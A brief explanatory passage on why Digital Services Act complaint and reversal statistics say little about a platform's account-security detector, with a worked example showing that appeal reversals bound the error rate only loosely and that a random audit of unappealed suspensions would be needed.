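The Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These totals can combine cases involving hijacked accounts, hate speech and counterfeit goods, so they may be little help in judging a particular security detector, and even separate figures would be hard to interpret.

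Suppose a marketplace suspends 1,000 accounts, 200 owners appeal, and staff reverse 120 of the decisions. The reversal rate is 60% of appeals but only 12% of suspensions. If the staff judged every appeal correctly, between 12% and 92% of the suspensions were wrong, depending on how many of the 800 unappealed ones were wrong. Some owners who didn't appeal were spammers, and others may have received a notice that gave them nothing to dispute. Better notices could therefore increase appeals and reversals without changing the detector. To estimate how often the detector is wrong, the marketplace would have to investigate a random sample of the 800 as carefully as it does the appeals.
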